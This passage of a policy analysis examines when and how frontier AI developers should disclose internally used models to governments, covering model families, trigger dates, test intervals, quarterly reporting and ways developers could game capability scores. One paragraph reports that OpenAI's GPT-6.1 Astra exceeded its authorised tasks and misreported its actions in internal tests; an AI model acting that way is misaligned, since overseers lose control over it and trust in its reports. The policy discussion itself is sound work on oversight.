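| 2 | 39 | 30% | 69% |
| 3 | 51 | 30% | 120% |

No single round reaches the one-third threshold, but after three rounds the developer has spent more on modifications than on the original model. A rule that measured changes from the original model would have applied in the second round.

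Changes of different kinds are harder to add up. Within a few months, a developer might fine-tune an internal model on its own code, let the model run programs, raise its computing budget tenfold and connect it to another model. Each change might fall below a different limit. Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change more continuously than products do, because internal systems have no customers who need a stable version and no release dates that would prompt someone to review the changes. A developer could stay below every limit without intending to evade disclosure, since four teams could each honestly judge their own change to be minor.

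### Counting changes across a family

A drafter can use the score to determine when a developer must first disclose a model, and the family to determine which other versions that disclosure covers. If the disclosed model scores 80 and a slightly altered copy scores 79, the developer only has to add the copy to the file, because the government already knows about the family. If the family hasn't been disclosed yet, its score should be the highest that any member achieves, so that the developer can't submit a weak version and hold back a strong one.

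The best-disclosed rule already adds up gains in score, and changes made between tests need to be added up too. A rule could require a new test when the combined changes to a model family since its last official test exceed any one of several limits, such as fine-tuning worth 15% of the original compute, a tenfold increase in run-time computing, or access to a new type of tool. The fine-tuning limit would have to be lower for a specialised skill. The count would reset after an official test, but not when a developer calls something a new version.

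For each version, the developer would need to record which earlier versions it was built from, the compute added, and the tools and budget staff gave it. This would add little work for a company that already tracks its experiments, but the repeated tests would cost more. If each cost as much as the $520,000 puzzle-game comparison described earlier, four a year would come to about $2.1 million for one model family. That is a fifth of the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre, so the developer would probably have to pay.

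As with any capability test, officials should use a version without safeguards. Otherwise, Fable's near-zero result on offensive tasks would hide what Mythos can do. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, internally, so the version officials need may already exist. It is also the version a thief would most want, and giving another organisation access to it adds another place it could leak from.

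Such a test overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the public product, so the file should describe each version's safeguards separately. The overstatement matters little if the score only triggers a report, but much more if officials use it to restrict the product. Anthropic objected that the June order amounted to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass.

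Ignoring model names has almost no downside. Officials still need to know exactly which version they tested, and they can identify it with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. In practice, the hash changes if any of the weights does. It works well as a label in the records, but the disclosure duty shouldn't depend on it, because a developer could then escape the duty by training the model for one more step.

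Distilled models are the hardest to classify. If a family includes only models derived from the same weights, a developer can easily keep a new model out of it by using distillation. But a definition that covers every model trained on another's answers may soon include everything the company makes, since developers routinely use older models to produce training data for newer ones. A small customer-service model could then end up in the same family as Mythos, though the fixed floor would exclude it if it scored low enough.

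A narrower rule would include a distilled model only if the developer used the old model's answers mainly to transfer its abilities, but officials would find that purpose hard to check. It may be safer to leave distilled models out of the family and rely on the score, as the rule must already do for a successor trained from scratch.

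## Deciding when the duty begins for models that are not released

Besides specifying which versions of a model it covers, a disclosure rule needs a date on which the duty begins. The current US framework sets this date by counting back from a model's planned release to customers. A model that is never released has no release date, so the duty needs another starting point.

### Why the developer's plans are a weak condition

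A rule could depend on whether the developer intends to release the model, but officials would find that intention hard to check. They would have to reconstruct it from internal messages, budgets and talks with customers, and the company's managers may disagree about the plan.

A company can also change its plans freely. Suppose it finishes a model at the start of March and truthfully tells officials that the model is for research only. In September it decides to sell the model from 1 November. Under a rule that requires access 30 days before release, the government gets access on 2 October, after staff have used the model for seven months. A company that had planned the sale all along could act the same way, and officials would struggle to tell the two apart.

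A company can also benefit greatly from a model without selling it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn that companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. If so, some of the most important models would be the least likely to have a release date.

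Intentions can still be useful if they can only make a duty begin earlier. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a company that has started training a model counts as a frontier developer if it has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power to exceed the law's threshold. A company gains little by hiding its plan, because the law covers it anyway once it has used that much computing power. A disclosure rule could likewise let a planned release start the duty early but not delay it.

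### Three unreleased models

Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before it announced the model on 7 April. In the model's system card (a technical report), Anthropic writes that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, its first such review. When it announced the model, it gave access only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Claude Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5, which the US government restricted in June 2026.

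Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes what staff used the model for, including research, training other models and security, sometimes with little human involvement. If the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 had already existed, it would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after staff got access. Government organisations were among the outside testers who received the model, so officials saw it even though no such legal duty existed.

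Anthropic decided on the limited release because of its test results, so there may have been no settled plan for a rule to examine when staff began using the model. The word "release" is also ambiguous here, since the system card describes a decision to release the model to partners but states in a footnote that "the model has not been released". Anthropic launched a stronger model, Fable 5, to the public in June, but Anthropic (2026) describes it as a version of a new model, not of Mythos Preview.

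Six weeks is not unusually long. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. For GPT-5, they found three weeks of outside testing, though OpenAI may have had the model for longer.

Under a rule based on release plans, officials would have to know whether a developer had cancelled a release or only postponed it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how this can be unclear. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and had not always reported its actions accurately. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* adds that OpenAI gave no new date, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's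 release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the company had scrapped the release.

Work on the model reportedly continued. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian newspaper article that cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI plans to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. It also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on complex tasks without human help. Doing better on those tasks doesn't prove it was better at hacking, so only a test could establish whether it had reached a threshold for cyber capability. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the standard that the model missed as one for models that go to users, which leaves open how staff may use the model.

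In October 2026, OpenAI also published mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, which shows that a model can do valuable work before any customer can use it. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but a security agency can learn very little from the proof about the model's cyber skills.

The public knows about these three models because their developers talked about them, so these cases can't show how many other models companies have kept to themselves, or for how long.

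### What current law counts as deployment

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use almost the same definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model, whether to use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. A company's own staff are not a third party, so internal use isn't deployment.

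Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count either. Without this exception, a developer that invited outside testers would trigger its legal duties early, which would discourage such testing. But a developer could describe a partner's early access as evaluation when the partner was using the model for its own work.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If Mythos Preview was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold, this duty arose when the cyber-defence partners got access, not when staff did.

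Both laws mention internal use separately. They require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how long the model is used, how much it is used or how much the company relies on the results. Anthropic would find it hard to deny that its use of Mythos Preview was extensive, since its risk report uses that word. A company that gave a new model to 30 researchers, who used it to design the next one, could argue that this use was extensive or that it wasn't.

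The company has to comply with its own framework, so extensive internal use of a model would oblige it to carry out the review described there. It still wouldn't have to notify the state about that model, although large developers must periodically send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

In New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) take effect on 1 January 2027. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), a copy of a related section checked on 10 November, gives the same date.

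New York also has a duty that begins before release. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.law), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Kwon and Casper note that the state learns from this which companies to watch, but not what models they have internally or how capable those models are.

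The EU's AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market" from "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper argued in January 2026 that this covers most internal use within the EU. Their argument is indirect because the Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. They rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage, under which a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since staff usually use a model with tools and other software, most internal models would qualify.

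The Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Another clause excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper think neither exemption should cover a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial work, though they acknowledge that the boundaries are untested. Delaney and colleagues were more cautious in April, writing that the Act doesn't specify whether internal use is in scope.

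Kwon and Casper expect the EU's AI Office to receive mainly a general description of a company's safety process for internal models, because the code of practice requires a detailed report only when a developer places a model on the market. But if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, the detailed report should be due as well, which creates some tension in their account. A drafter who wants to cover internal models should do so in the main text of the law, so that the duty doesn't depend on this chain of definitions.

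The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not they release anything. But the ban that enforces the bill applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". Officials also can't request the weights of a model they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the duty to cooperate for years with an internal model, and officials might never find out.

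### Comparing the possible starting points

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The event that starts a disclosure duty needs to meet the same criteria, although the earliest events are often the hardest to verify.

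In this invented example, a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 15 June but cancels the release on 10 May:

| Starting point | Date | Compared with first staff use |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that the model will reach the bar | 5 January | 56 days before |
| A checkpoint reaches the bar | 16 February | 14 days before |
| First staff use | 2 March | same day |
| End of training | 30 March | 28 days after |
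| 30 days after first staff use | 1 April | 30 days after |
| 30 days before release | would have been 16 May | never, because of the cancellation |

Basing the duty on a forecast gives officials the most time to prepare. Before a large training run, a company reserves computing power and approves a budget, and an auditor can inspect both. Those records indicate the size of the run but not how good the model will be at hacking. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, so a forecast based on that trend would have been too low. A developer could also postpone the duty by planning a small run and extending it later. An early duty would also require companies to report runs that fail, and the government would hold secret plans that it could leak. A short notice of any very large run would give officials enough information to schedule their tests.

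The America First Policy Institute wants the duty to begin when any version of a model, including a checkpoint, reaches the threshold. A checkpoint provides better evidence than a forecast because there is a saved file and a test result. Developers already do some of this testing. Anthropic, for example, evaluates several snapshots of a model and looks at the trend during training. However, a developer can postpone the duty by testing fewer checkpoints or testing them less thoroughly. An unfinished model may also score badly because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. The main drawback is that developers have to test during training, and officials may spend time on a version that the developer replaces a week later.

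Starting the duty at the end of training would usually produce one report per model, but that date is less exact than it looks. A developer can keep fine-tuning an internal model indefinitely, so a company that wanted to postpone the duty could leave a small training job running. Staff may also start using a model before its training is over. Anthropic gave its staff an "early version" of Mythos Preview in February, while most of the evaluations in the system card come from a later, final snapshot. A rule could avoid some of these problems by counting from the end of the main training run and ignoring later fine-tuning.

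First staff use is closer to the harm that worries the government, because employees can't misuse a model they can't access. It should also leave a record. Anthropic's 24-hour review ended with a decision to give staff access, and OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must go through before internal use. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that at least two leading developers could give the date when staff use began.

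Kwon and Casper object that a model may move gradually from experiments into everyday work, with no single moment of deployment. A company could keep it in "testing" for months while the testers used it to write real code. The rule could define use as anything other than training or measuring the model, but a single task can both produce useful work and help improve the model.

One alternative is to start the duty when a model's cumulative inference compute, the total computing power it has used to answer requests, reaches a set limit. This would be harder to game, and it would limit how much anyone could do with the model before the duty began. If the limit were 10 billion tokens, for example, and each user consumed 5 million a day, 2,000 engineers would reach it in one day and 50 testers in 40 days. But those 50 testers might be the company's best researchers, so the limit works better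 as a backstop than as the only condition.

The main drawback of waiting for first use is that a thief could steal the model before then. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder. But the theft of a model that defenders have never seen could do more damage. Someone who worries mainly about theft should therefore prefer the checkpoint, though waiting for first use loses little if the main worry is misuse by employees.

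A set number of days gives the developer time to prepare its report. The deadline works much better when counted from a past event, such as the first day of use, than back from a planned one, such as a release, which the company can cancel. But a long period delays disclosure considerably, since 30 days is half the two-month lead that the institute attributes to undisclosed models. The rule could instead require the developer to send a short notice within three days, identifying the model and its date of first use, and to report test results within 30 days.

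No single starting point covers every case, so the duty should begin at the first of three events: a checkpoint reaches the bar, staff or automated systems start using the model, or a fixed period passes after the main training run. The third covers a finished model that the developer puts into storage. After the second or third event, the developer would still have to find out whether the model had reached the bar. Under this rule, a developer couldn't avoid the duty by changing its release plans.

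Kwon and Casper warn that a badly placed threshold could burden legitimate research, which is a good reason to ask developers for very little at first. Officials would still know that the model exists, and they can leave a full evaluation until it is closer to its final form, as they reportedly prefer to do now.

### Why a test-based duty needs a duty to test

If a duty begins when a model reaches a certain score, a developer can avoid the duty by not testing the model. In the example, the checkpoint saved on 16 February was good enough to reach the bar. If nobody tests that checkpoint until 20 April, a rule about models that "have scored" at the bar won't apply until then, seven weeks after staff started using the model.

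Changing the wording to cover models that "would score" at the bar makes the duty begin in February, but it also makes a violation hard to prove. The developer can truthfully say in March that it doesn't know the score. To show that it should have disclosed the model, officials would have to test the old checkpoint later, which they could do only if the company had kept it.

The rule therefore needs a separate duty to test, triggered by events that don't depend on a score, such as first use by staff, a certain amount of added computing power or the passage of time. It also needs a consequence for missing a test. For example, the rule could presume that an untested model has reached the bar until the developer shows otherwise, similar to the EU's presumption about models above its compute threshold.

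This presumption would be harsh if it applied to every small model a company trains. Setting a minimum amount of training compute would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small model distilled from a very strong one. It is safer to start with the practice tasks described earlier and run the full test only on models that come close to the disclosure threshold.

A test before first use would delay the developer's work. Anthropic's review shows that a company can accept a one-day delay, but that review examined the model's behaviour and did not fully test its cyber skills. Early results can also be wrong. Anthropic reports finding oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. The practice test could therefore come before first use, and the full test within the next 30 days. The developer would not have to wait for the government's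 response to either.

### How often to test

The interval between tests determines how much a model can improve unnoticed. If its score rises by r points a week and the margin is d points, testing every d/r weeks keeps the gain between tests within the margin. For example, with a gain of one point a week and a margin of five points, the developer would test every five weeks.

A calendar is easy to check, but a developer with twice as many chips may make the same progress in about half the time. An interval based on training compute adjusts for this. Suppose a model gains b points each time its training compute doubles. If compute grows by a factor of k between tests, the gain is:

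b × log₂(k)

To keep this within the margin, k can be at most 2^(d/b). With b at 8 points and a margin of 5, the developer must test again whenever compute has grown by about 54%. The table compares this with longer intervals over a training run in which compute grows tenfold:

| Test again when compute has grown by a factor of | Largest gain between tests | Tests before the final one |
|---|---|---|
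| 1.54 | 5 points | 5 |
| 2 | 8 points | 3 |
| 4 | 16 points | 1 |

METR's template for developers behind the frontier uses a factor of four. That factor may be reasonable for a company whose models are far below a dangerous level, but in this example it would allow a gain more than three times as large as the margin.

Nobody knows b in advance, but officials could estimate it from the developer's previous models and shorten the interval if the new model improves faster than expected. Skills also don't improve at a steady rate, so the formula is only a rough guide to the interval.

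Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If a model that is really below the bar has a 5% chance of reaching it by luck in each of six independent tests, it has about a 26% chance of doing so at least once. The developer should be able to repeat a surprising test before filing a report, but the rule should limit the number of repeats and require the developer to keep all the results.

Training compute also doesn't measure improvements from better tools or more computing power at run time. According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's code of practice calls for new evaluations when a model's training compute, inference compute or permissions change. A disclosure rule could also require regular tests, such as every three months, for any model that staff are using. A model in storage wouldn't need these tests, but the developer would have to test it before anyone used it again.

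The direct cost of testing would probably be small for a leading developer. If one cyber test cost about $26,000, the price of the most expensive run of the puzzle games, six tests each of the new model and the reference model would cost about $312,000, or roughly 0.3% of a $100 million training run. Staff time and any delay to training would add to this.

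## Reporting on a fixed schedule instead

Each starting point so far depends on someone recognising an event, such as a test result or the first day of staff use. A developer could instead report on fixed dates, such as the end of each month or quarter, and describe its most capable models at the time. The America First Policy Institute includes monthly reports among its options. Nobody would have to decide when a model came into use, and a missing report would be obvious because officials would know when it was due.

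### Why a release is a poor deadline

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, prefers quarterly reporting to reporting duties tied to a release. His argument is mainly about what companies should tell the public, but much of it also applies to what they report to governments.

Releasing a model is already complicated and rushed. If a company can't release a model without a report, Greenblatt expects managers to press staff to finish the report on time, even if the quality suffers. He also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from internal use. By the time a company releases a model, its staff have probably been using it, and someone could already have stolen it. A deadline at release implies that the danger begins then, and Greenblatt worries that people would act as if it did, even if they knew better.

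Greenblatt thinks the lack of reports on unreleased models is most serious if secrecy or AI-assisted research lets a company's internal models get far ahead of its public ones, for example by more than a year's progress at the 2025 rate.

Greenblatt would have companies report every quarter or, as a second choice, within about a month of a release. The quarterly report could also cover unreleased models that have been used internally for longer than a set period and are non-trivially more capable than anything the company has released. A drafter could add a fixed capability floor, if capability can be measured reliably. Companies could also delay disclosure, perhaps by a few months, to reduce the risk of revealing a coming product.

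A narrower rule would cover only internal models that are "way more capable" than public ones. Greenblatt warns that this is hard to define and that companies could stretch it without doing anything brazen. For example, Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model, scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A company could honestly call a lead of 8 or 12.5 points either large or modest. "Non-trivially" is vague too, but a company would find it much harder to argue that a 12.5-point lead was trivial.

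A stricter rule would require a report before staff start using a model. Greenblatt opposes this unless AI progress accelerates sharply. He thinks such a rule would make the rush worse and would become harder to write as training and internal use grow more complex. He also expects resistance from companies that don't want to reveal unreleased models.

He accepts that, under a fixed schedule, staff may use a model for weeks before the company reports on it. Until then, the last report has to serve as evidence about the new model. He thinks this is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for whatever it might plausibly build in the next several months, ideally six. If AI systems greatly accelerated AI research, companies couldn't keep their safeguards that far ahead and would have to report more often.

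The argument about rushing is strongest against a rule that makes a company finish its paperwork before proceeding. It has little force against the short notice suggested earlier, which is due three days after first use and delays nothing. The delay of a few months that Greenblatt would tolerate suits public reports better than confidential ones, because a confidential report reveals less to competitors and an agency needs early notice of a model to prepare defences against it.

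Fixed schedules can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's safety policy once required evaluations at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. But these were full evaluations, and listing models with scores the company already has would take much less work.

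Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now favours the kind of early duty that Greenblatt opposes. On 30 November 2026, he proposed legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin training it or using it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more advanced ones, Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports. The wait is meant to slow the use of AI to build better AI. It would also give staff time to write a report, and rushing the report wouldn't let them use the model for development any sooner.

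### Combining a schedule with events

A drafter doesn't have to choose between dates and events. The guide by Delaney and colleagues asks developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They then work through three questions:

1. **Does the system pose a higher risk than any the developer has released?** It does if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new kind of training that makes hidden bad behaviour harder to rule out. If it doesn't, the developer has only its ordinary reporting duties.
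2. **Has anything invalidated the last safety case?** The answer is yes if there isn't one yet, if the risk from the system's abilities, inclinations or opportunities to cause harm has increased, or if there has been a serious and unforeseen incident. The developer then has 14 days to send a full report, or a shorter one if only part of the argument has failed.
3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends another, which can repeat most of the last one if little has changed.

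Suppose a developer gives staff a new model on 10 January that is stronger than anything it sells. The model has no safety case, so a full report is due by 24 January. On 20 February, the developer lets the model start training runs without approval. This gives the model more opportunity to cause harm, so a shorter report is due by 6 March. Engineers then make dozens of small changes, none of which invalidates the safety case. The quarterly report covers the combined effect of these changes.

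A law based on this guide would have to specify whether the shorter report restarts the three months. If it does, a developer could keep postponing the quarterly review by releasing a series of narrow updates. The developer also answers the first two questions itself, and both require judgement, while the third only requires checking the date.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. A fixed schedule is probably easier to enforce and verify. Reports triggered by significant changes could be more informative, but they could strain a company's staff and they depend on the company to monitor itself. The paper proposes a report whenever a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It leaves defining "significant change" precisely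 to future work, and concedes that frequent changes could encourage companies to rush their reports or do them improperly.

Charnock and colleagues also prefer a standalone report to a section in the system card that accompanies a release. A company might use an internal model for research or evaluations that aren't tied to a product, and a system card could easily leave that use out. They expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models. That inventory might be the most useful part for a security agency.

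### Scheduled reports that already exist

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" (quoted by Delaney and colleagues). Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar summaries, which Charnock and colleagues describe as confidential.

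These laws require a summary of risk assessments, not a list of models, so a developer could probably comply without giving any benchmark scores or revealing how far its best internal model is ahead of its products. Congress could also override the state laws. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced a significant amount of state law.

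Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, with some redactions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider their contents broadly consistent with what California expects in its quarterly summaries. Version 3.4 of the company's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets these rules:

- **Timing.** Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each describes the position on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication.
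- **Scope.** The report covers every publicly deployed model. It covers an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from automated research, or from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies.
- **Updates between reports.** Anthropic publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks of these kinds significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public.

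The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. Its scope also fits the US framework poorly, since that framework concerns cyber capabilities. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations, and neither of the two risks that bring an internal model into a report includes them. An internal model that was much better at hacking but no better at research might not qualify.

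Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is good evidence that scheduled reporting can reveal an unreleased model. It disclosed Model 2, which staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release the model, so a duty tied to release would never have applied. Axios doesn't say when staff began using it, so it's unclear how long they had used it before the report disclosed it.

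Mythos Preview is a less favourable example. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 Risk Report makes claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Staff began using Mythos Preview late that month. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, before the next scheduled report, which would have come in May at the earliest.

### How long officials would wait

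Suppose a developer reports every T days, and each report describes the models staff were using L days before filing. If staff start using new models at random times, officials learn of a model an average of T/2 + L days after staff start using it, and at most T + L days after.

The last column below gives the share of models that would already be public when officials received the report. The figures are based on the America First Policy Institute's two-month lead, counted as 61 days between first staff use and public release.

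| Reports | Position described | Average delay | Longest delay | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | day of filing | 15 days | 30 days | none |
| Monthly | 30 days earlier | 45 days | 60 days | none |
| Quarterly | day of filing | 46 days | 91 days | 33% |
| Quarterly | 30 days earlier | 76 days | 121 days | 66% |
| Every six months | 30 days earlier | 121 days | 212 days | 83% |

With quarterly reports, the average delay would use up three-quarters of the two-month lead, even with no gap before filing. Monthly reports would leave officials about six and a half weeks on average. The last row uses the longest interval and gap that Anthropic's policy allows, though an update between reports could shorten the wait.

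The result depends heavily on the lead. With Mythos Preview's lead of 42 days, more than half of quarterly reports would arrive too late. But Amodei told a critic, in a reply that thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June. That is more than three months, so a quarterly report without a gap would have arrived before the general release. If a company never releases a model, even a slow schedule is better than a rule that counts back from a release.

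Faster progress makes a fixed interval less useful. In the earlier example, a model's score rose by one point a week and the margin was 5 points. The model could gain 13 points between quarterly reports but only about 4 between monthly ones. If progress doubled, it could gain almost 9 points between monthly reports, and the developer would need to report about every two and a half weeks to stay within the margin.

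### Planning around the dates

A developer that knows the reporting dates can plan around them. If its quarterly reports list only the models in use on 30 June and 30 September, staff could use a strong model from 1 July to 20 September and start using its successor on 1 October. Neither model would appear in the September report, although staff would have used the first for almost 12 weeks.

Anthropic's policy is vulnerable to this because it covers models that the company has deployed "as of" the coverage date, although the separate 30-day update could still apply. There is no evidence that Anthropic has timed its use of a model this way. The company also has a legitimate reason for the gap between the coverage date and publication: it wants time to write a thorough report without last-minute changes. A rule can close the loophole by covering every model that staff or automated systems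 have used at any time since the last report.

Flexible dates also make gaming possible. If reports are due every three to six months, a developer could file one early, just before it starts using a strong model, and then wait the full six months to file the next. California's "another reasonable schedule" provision could allow something similar. Officials can prevent this by setting the dates themselves. They could also ask for a list of the models in use on a randomly chosen past day, which would be hard to prepare for.

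The figures in a report can also depend on timing. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing what share of a company's internal inference compute goes to the models it uses for sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. A developer that reported quarterly could do its heaviest work in the first two months, which that average would miss. Averaging over the whole quarter would avoid this.

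Greenblatt's condition that a model must have been in use for a set period has a similar weakness. If the period is 60 days, a developer could retrain the model slightly on day 59 and claim that the count starts again. The rule should therefore count use across the whole model family.

Developers that report on a fixed schedule should still have a duty to test their models, because a developer can honestly leave an untested model out of a list of its most capable ones. The list should also cover more than the best model, or a close second would go unreported.

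Monthly reports would work best alongside the notice due after first use. If staff failed to recognise an event that required notice, the next monthly list should still include the model. The developer would then have to falsify the list to hide the model, which is much riskier than claiming that no notice was due.

### Duties that attach to the company

Many of these difficulties arise because the disclosure duty applies to individual models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based regulation, which covers developers that pass a threshold, such as a set level of spending on AI research and development.

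A large developer would then have to report regularly, regardless of what it called its models, how it changed them or whether it released them. Officials could also ask about risks that aren't specific to one model, such as those from poor security for all the company's weights or from several systems working together.

A revenue threshold could miss some developers, though. California's quarterly reporting duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has released no models, may have little or no revenue. A spending threshold would be more likely to cover it.

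Entity-based regulation settles which companies must report, but not the details of what they report. If a law requires each large developer to report its most capable models, the drafter still has to define a model, choose the tests and decide how soon a report is due. The drafter could avoid those decisions by requiring only a general account of how the company manages risk, but a security agency wouldn't learn from it that a particular model had become much better at hacking.

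A company threshold can also be gamed. A developer could move its most advanced research into a separate firm that spends just under the limit. The rule should therefore count companies under common control together, along with any firm that trains models mainly on another's behalf. It would also need to require reports from some developers based on their model's score, so that it covers a small independent laboratory with a strong model.

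## Checking the developer's figures and limiting the gain from evasion

The developer produces most of the figures in a report, whether the report follows a fixed schedule or an event. A developer that wants to avoid disclosure can gain by distorting either the new model's score or the reference model's.

### Distorting either score

Suppose a developer's best disclosed model would score 80 under ordinary test conditions, its new model would score 90, and the margin is 5 points. The gain is 10 points, so the developer has to report the new model. But suppose it tested the old model under unusually generous conditions, which added 4 points, and now tests the new one poorly, which takes off 3. The scores on file are 84 and 87, and no report is due. In general:

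recorded gain = true gain − boost to the reference score − shortfall in the new score

The developer can therefore hide any gain smaller than the margin, the boost and the shortfall combined, which is 12 points here.

One boosted reference score can spare a developer several later reports, as in the earlier example of three new models. Boosting is also harder to object to than poor testing, because a security agency would want the developer to give a model good tools and a large computing budget. It distorts the comparison only when the developer doesn't do the same for the next model.

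A model can score low because of weak elicitation, meaning that the developer put little effort into the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out its best performance. The developer may also have submitted a version that doesn't represent what staff use, or left out the tests on which the model does best. None of these requires test-detecting software like Volkswagen's, and each can happen innocently when a team is short of time, so officials can rarely infer intent from the score alone.

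The clearest evidence of selective submission comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where companies wanted high scores. The site ranks models by the votes of users, who compare two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the results they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

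A developer that tests several versions of each model could file the best result for its old model and the worst for its new one, making the improvement look smaller. On a 200-task test with a true success rate near 60%, the best of 27 equally capable versions would score about 7 percentage points too high by luck, and the worst about 7 points too low. A new model that was 14 points better could therefore look no better than the old one. A rule can reduce this by requiring the developer to hand over every result, including those from versions it dropped.

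### What each check can show

Testing both models under the same conditions removes most of the gain from a boosted reference score, because the generous conditions help the new model too. It helps less if the developer tests both models equally badly. The comparison between them may still be fair, but the scores can fall below a fixed floor. For example, suppose the floor is 70 and, if tested well, the reference model would score 72 and the new model 80. If poor testing lowers both scores by 15 points, the gap is still 8 points, but the new model scores 65, which is below the floor, so the developer doesn't have to report it.

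An independent tester can catch a developer that underreports its model's score by not trying hard enough in testing, because the tester decides how hard to try. If the developer reports 79 and the tester gets 88, the developer's figure was too low. But if the tester also gets 79, the model may still be capable of more. The tester also can't test anything the developer doesn't hand over.

Who chooses the tester also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors the companies choose. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose disclosure of financial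 ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

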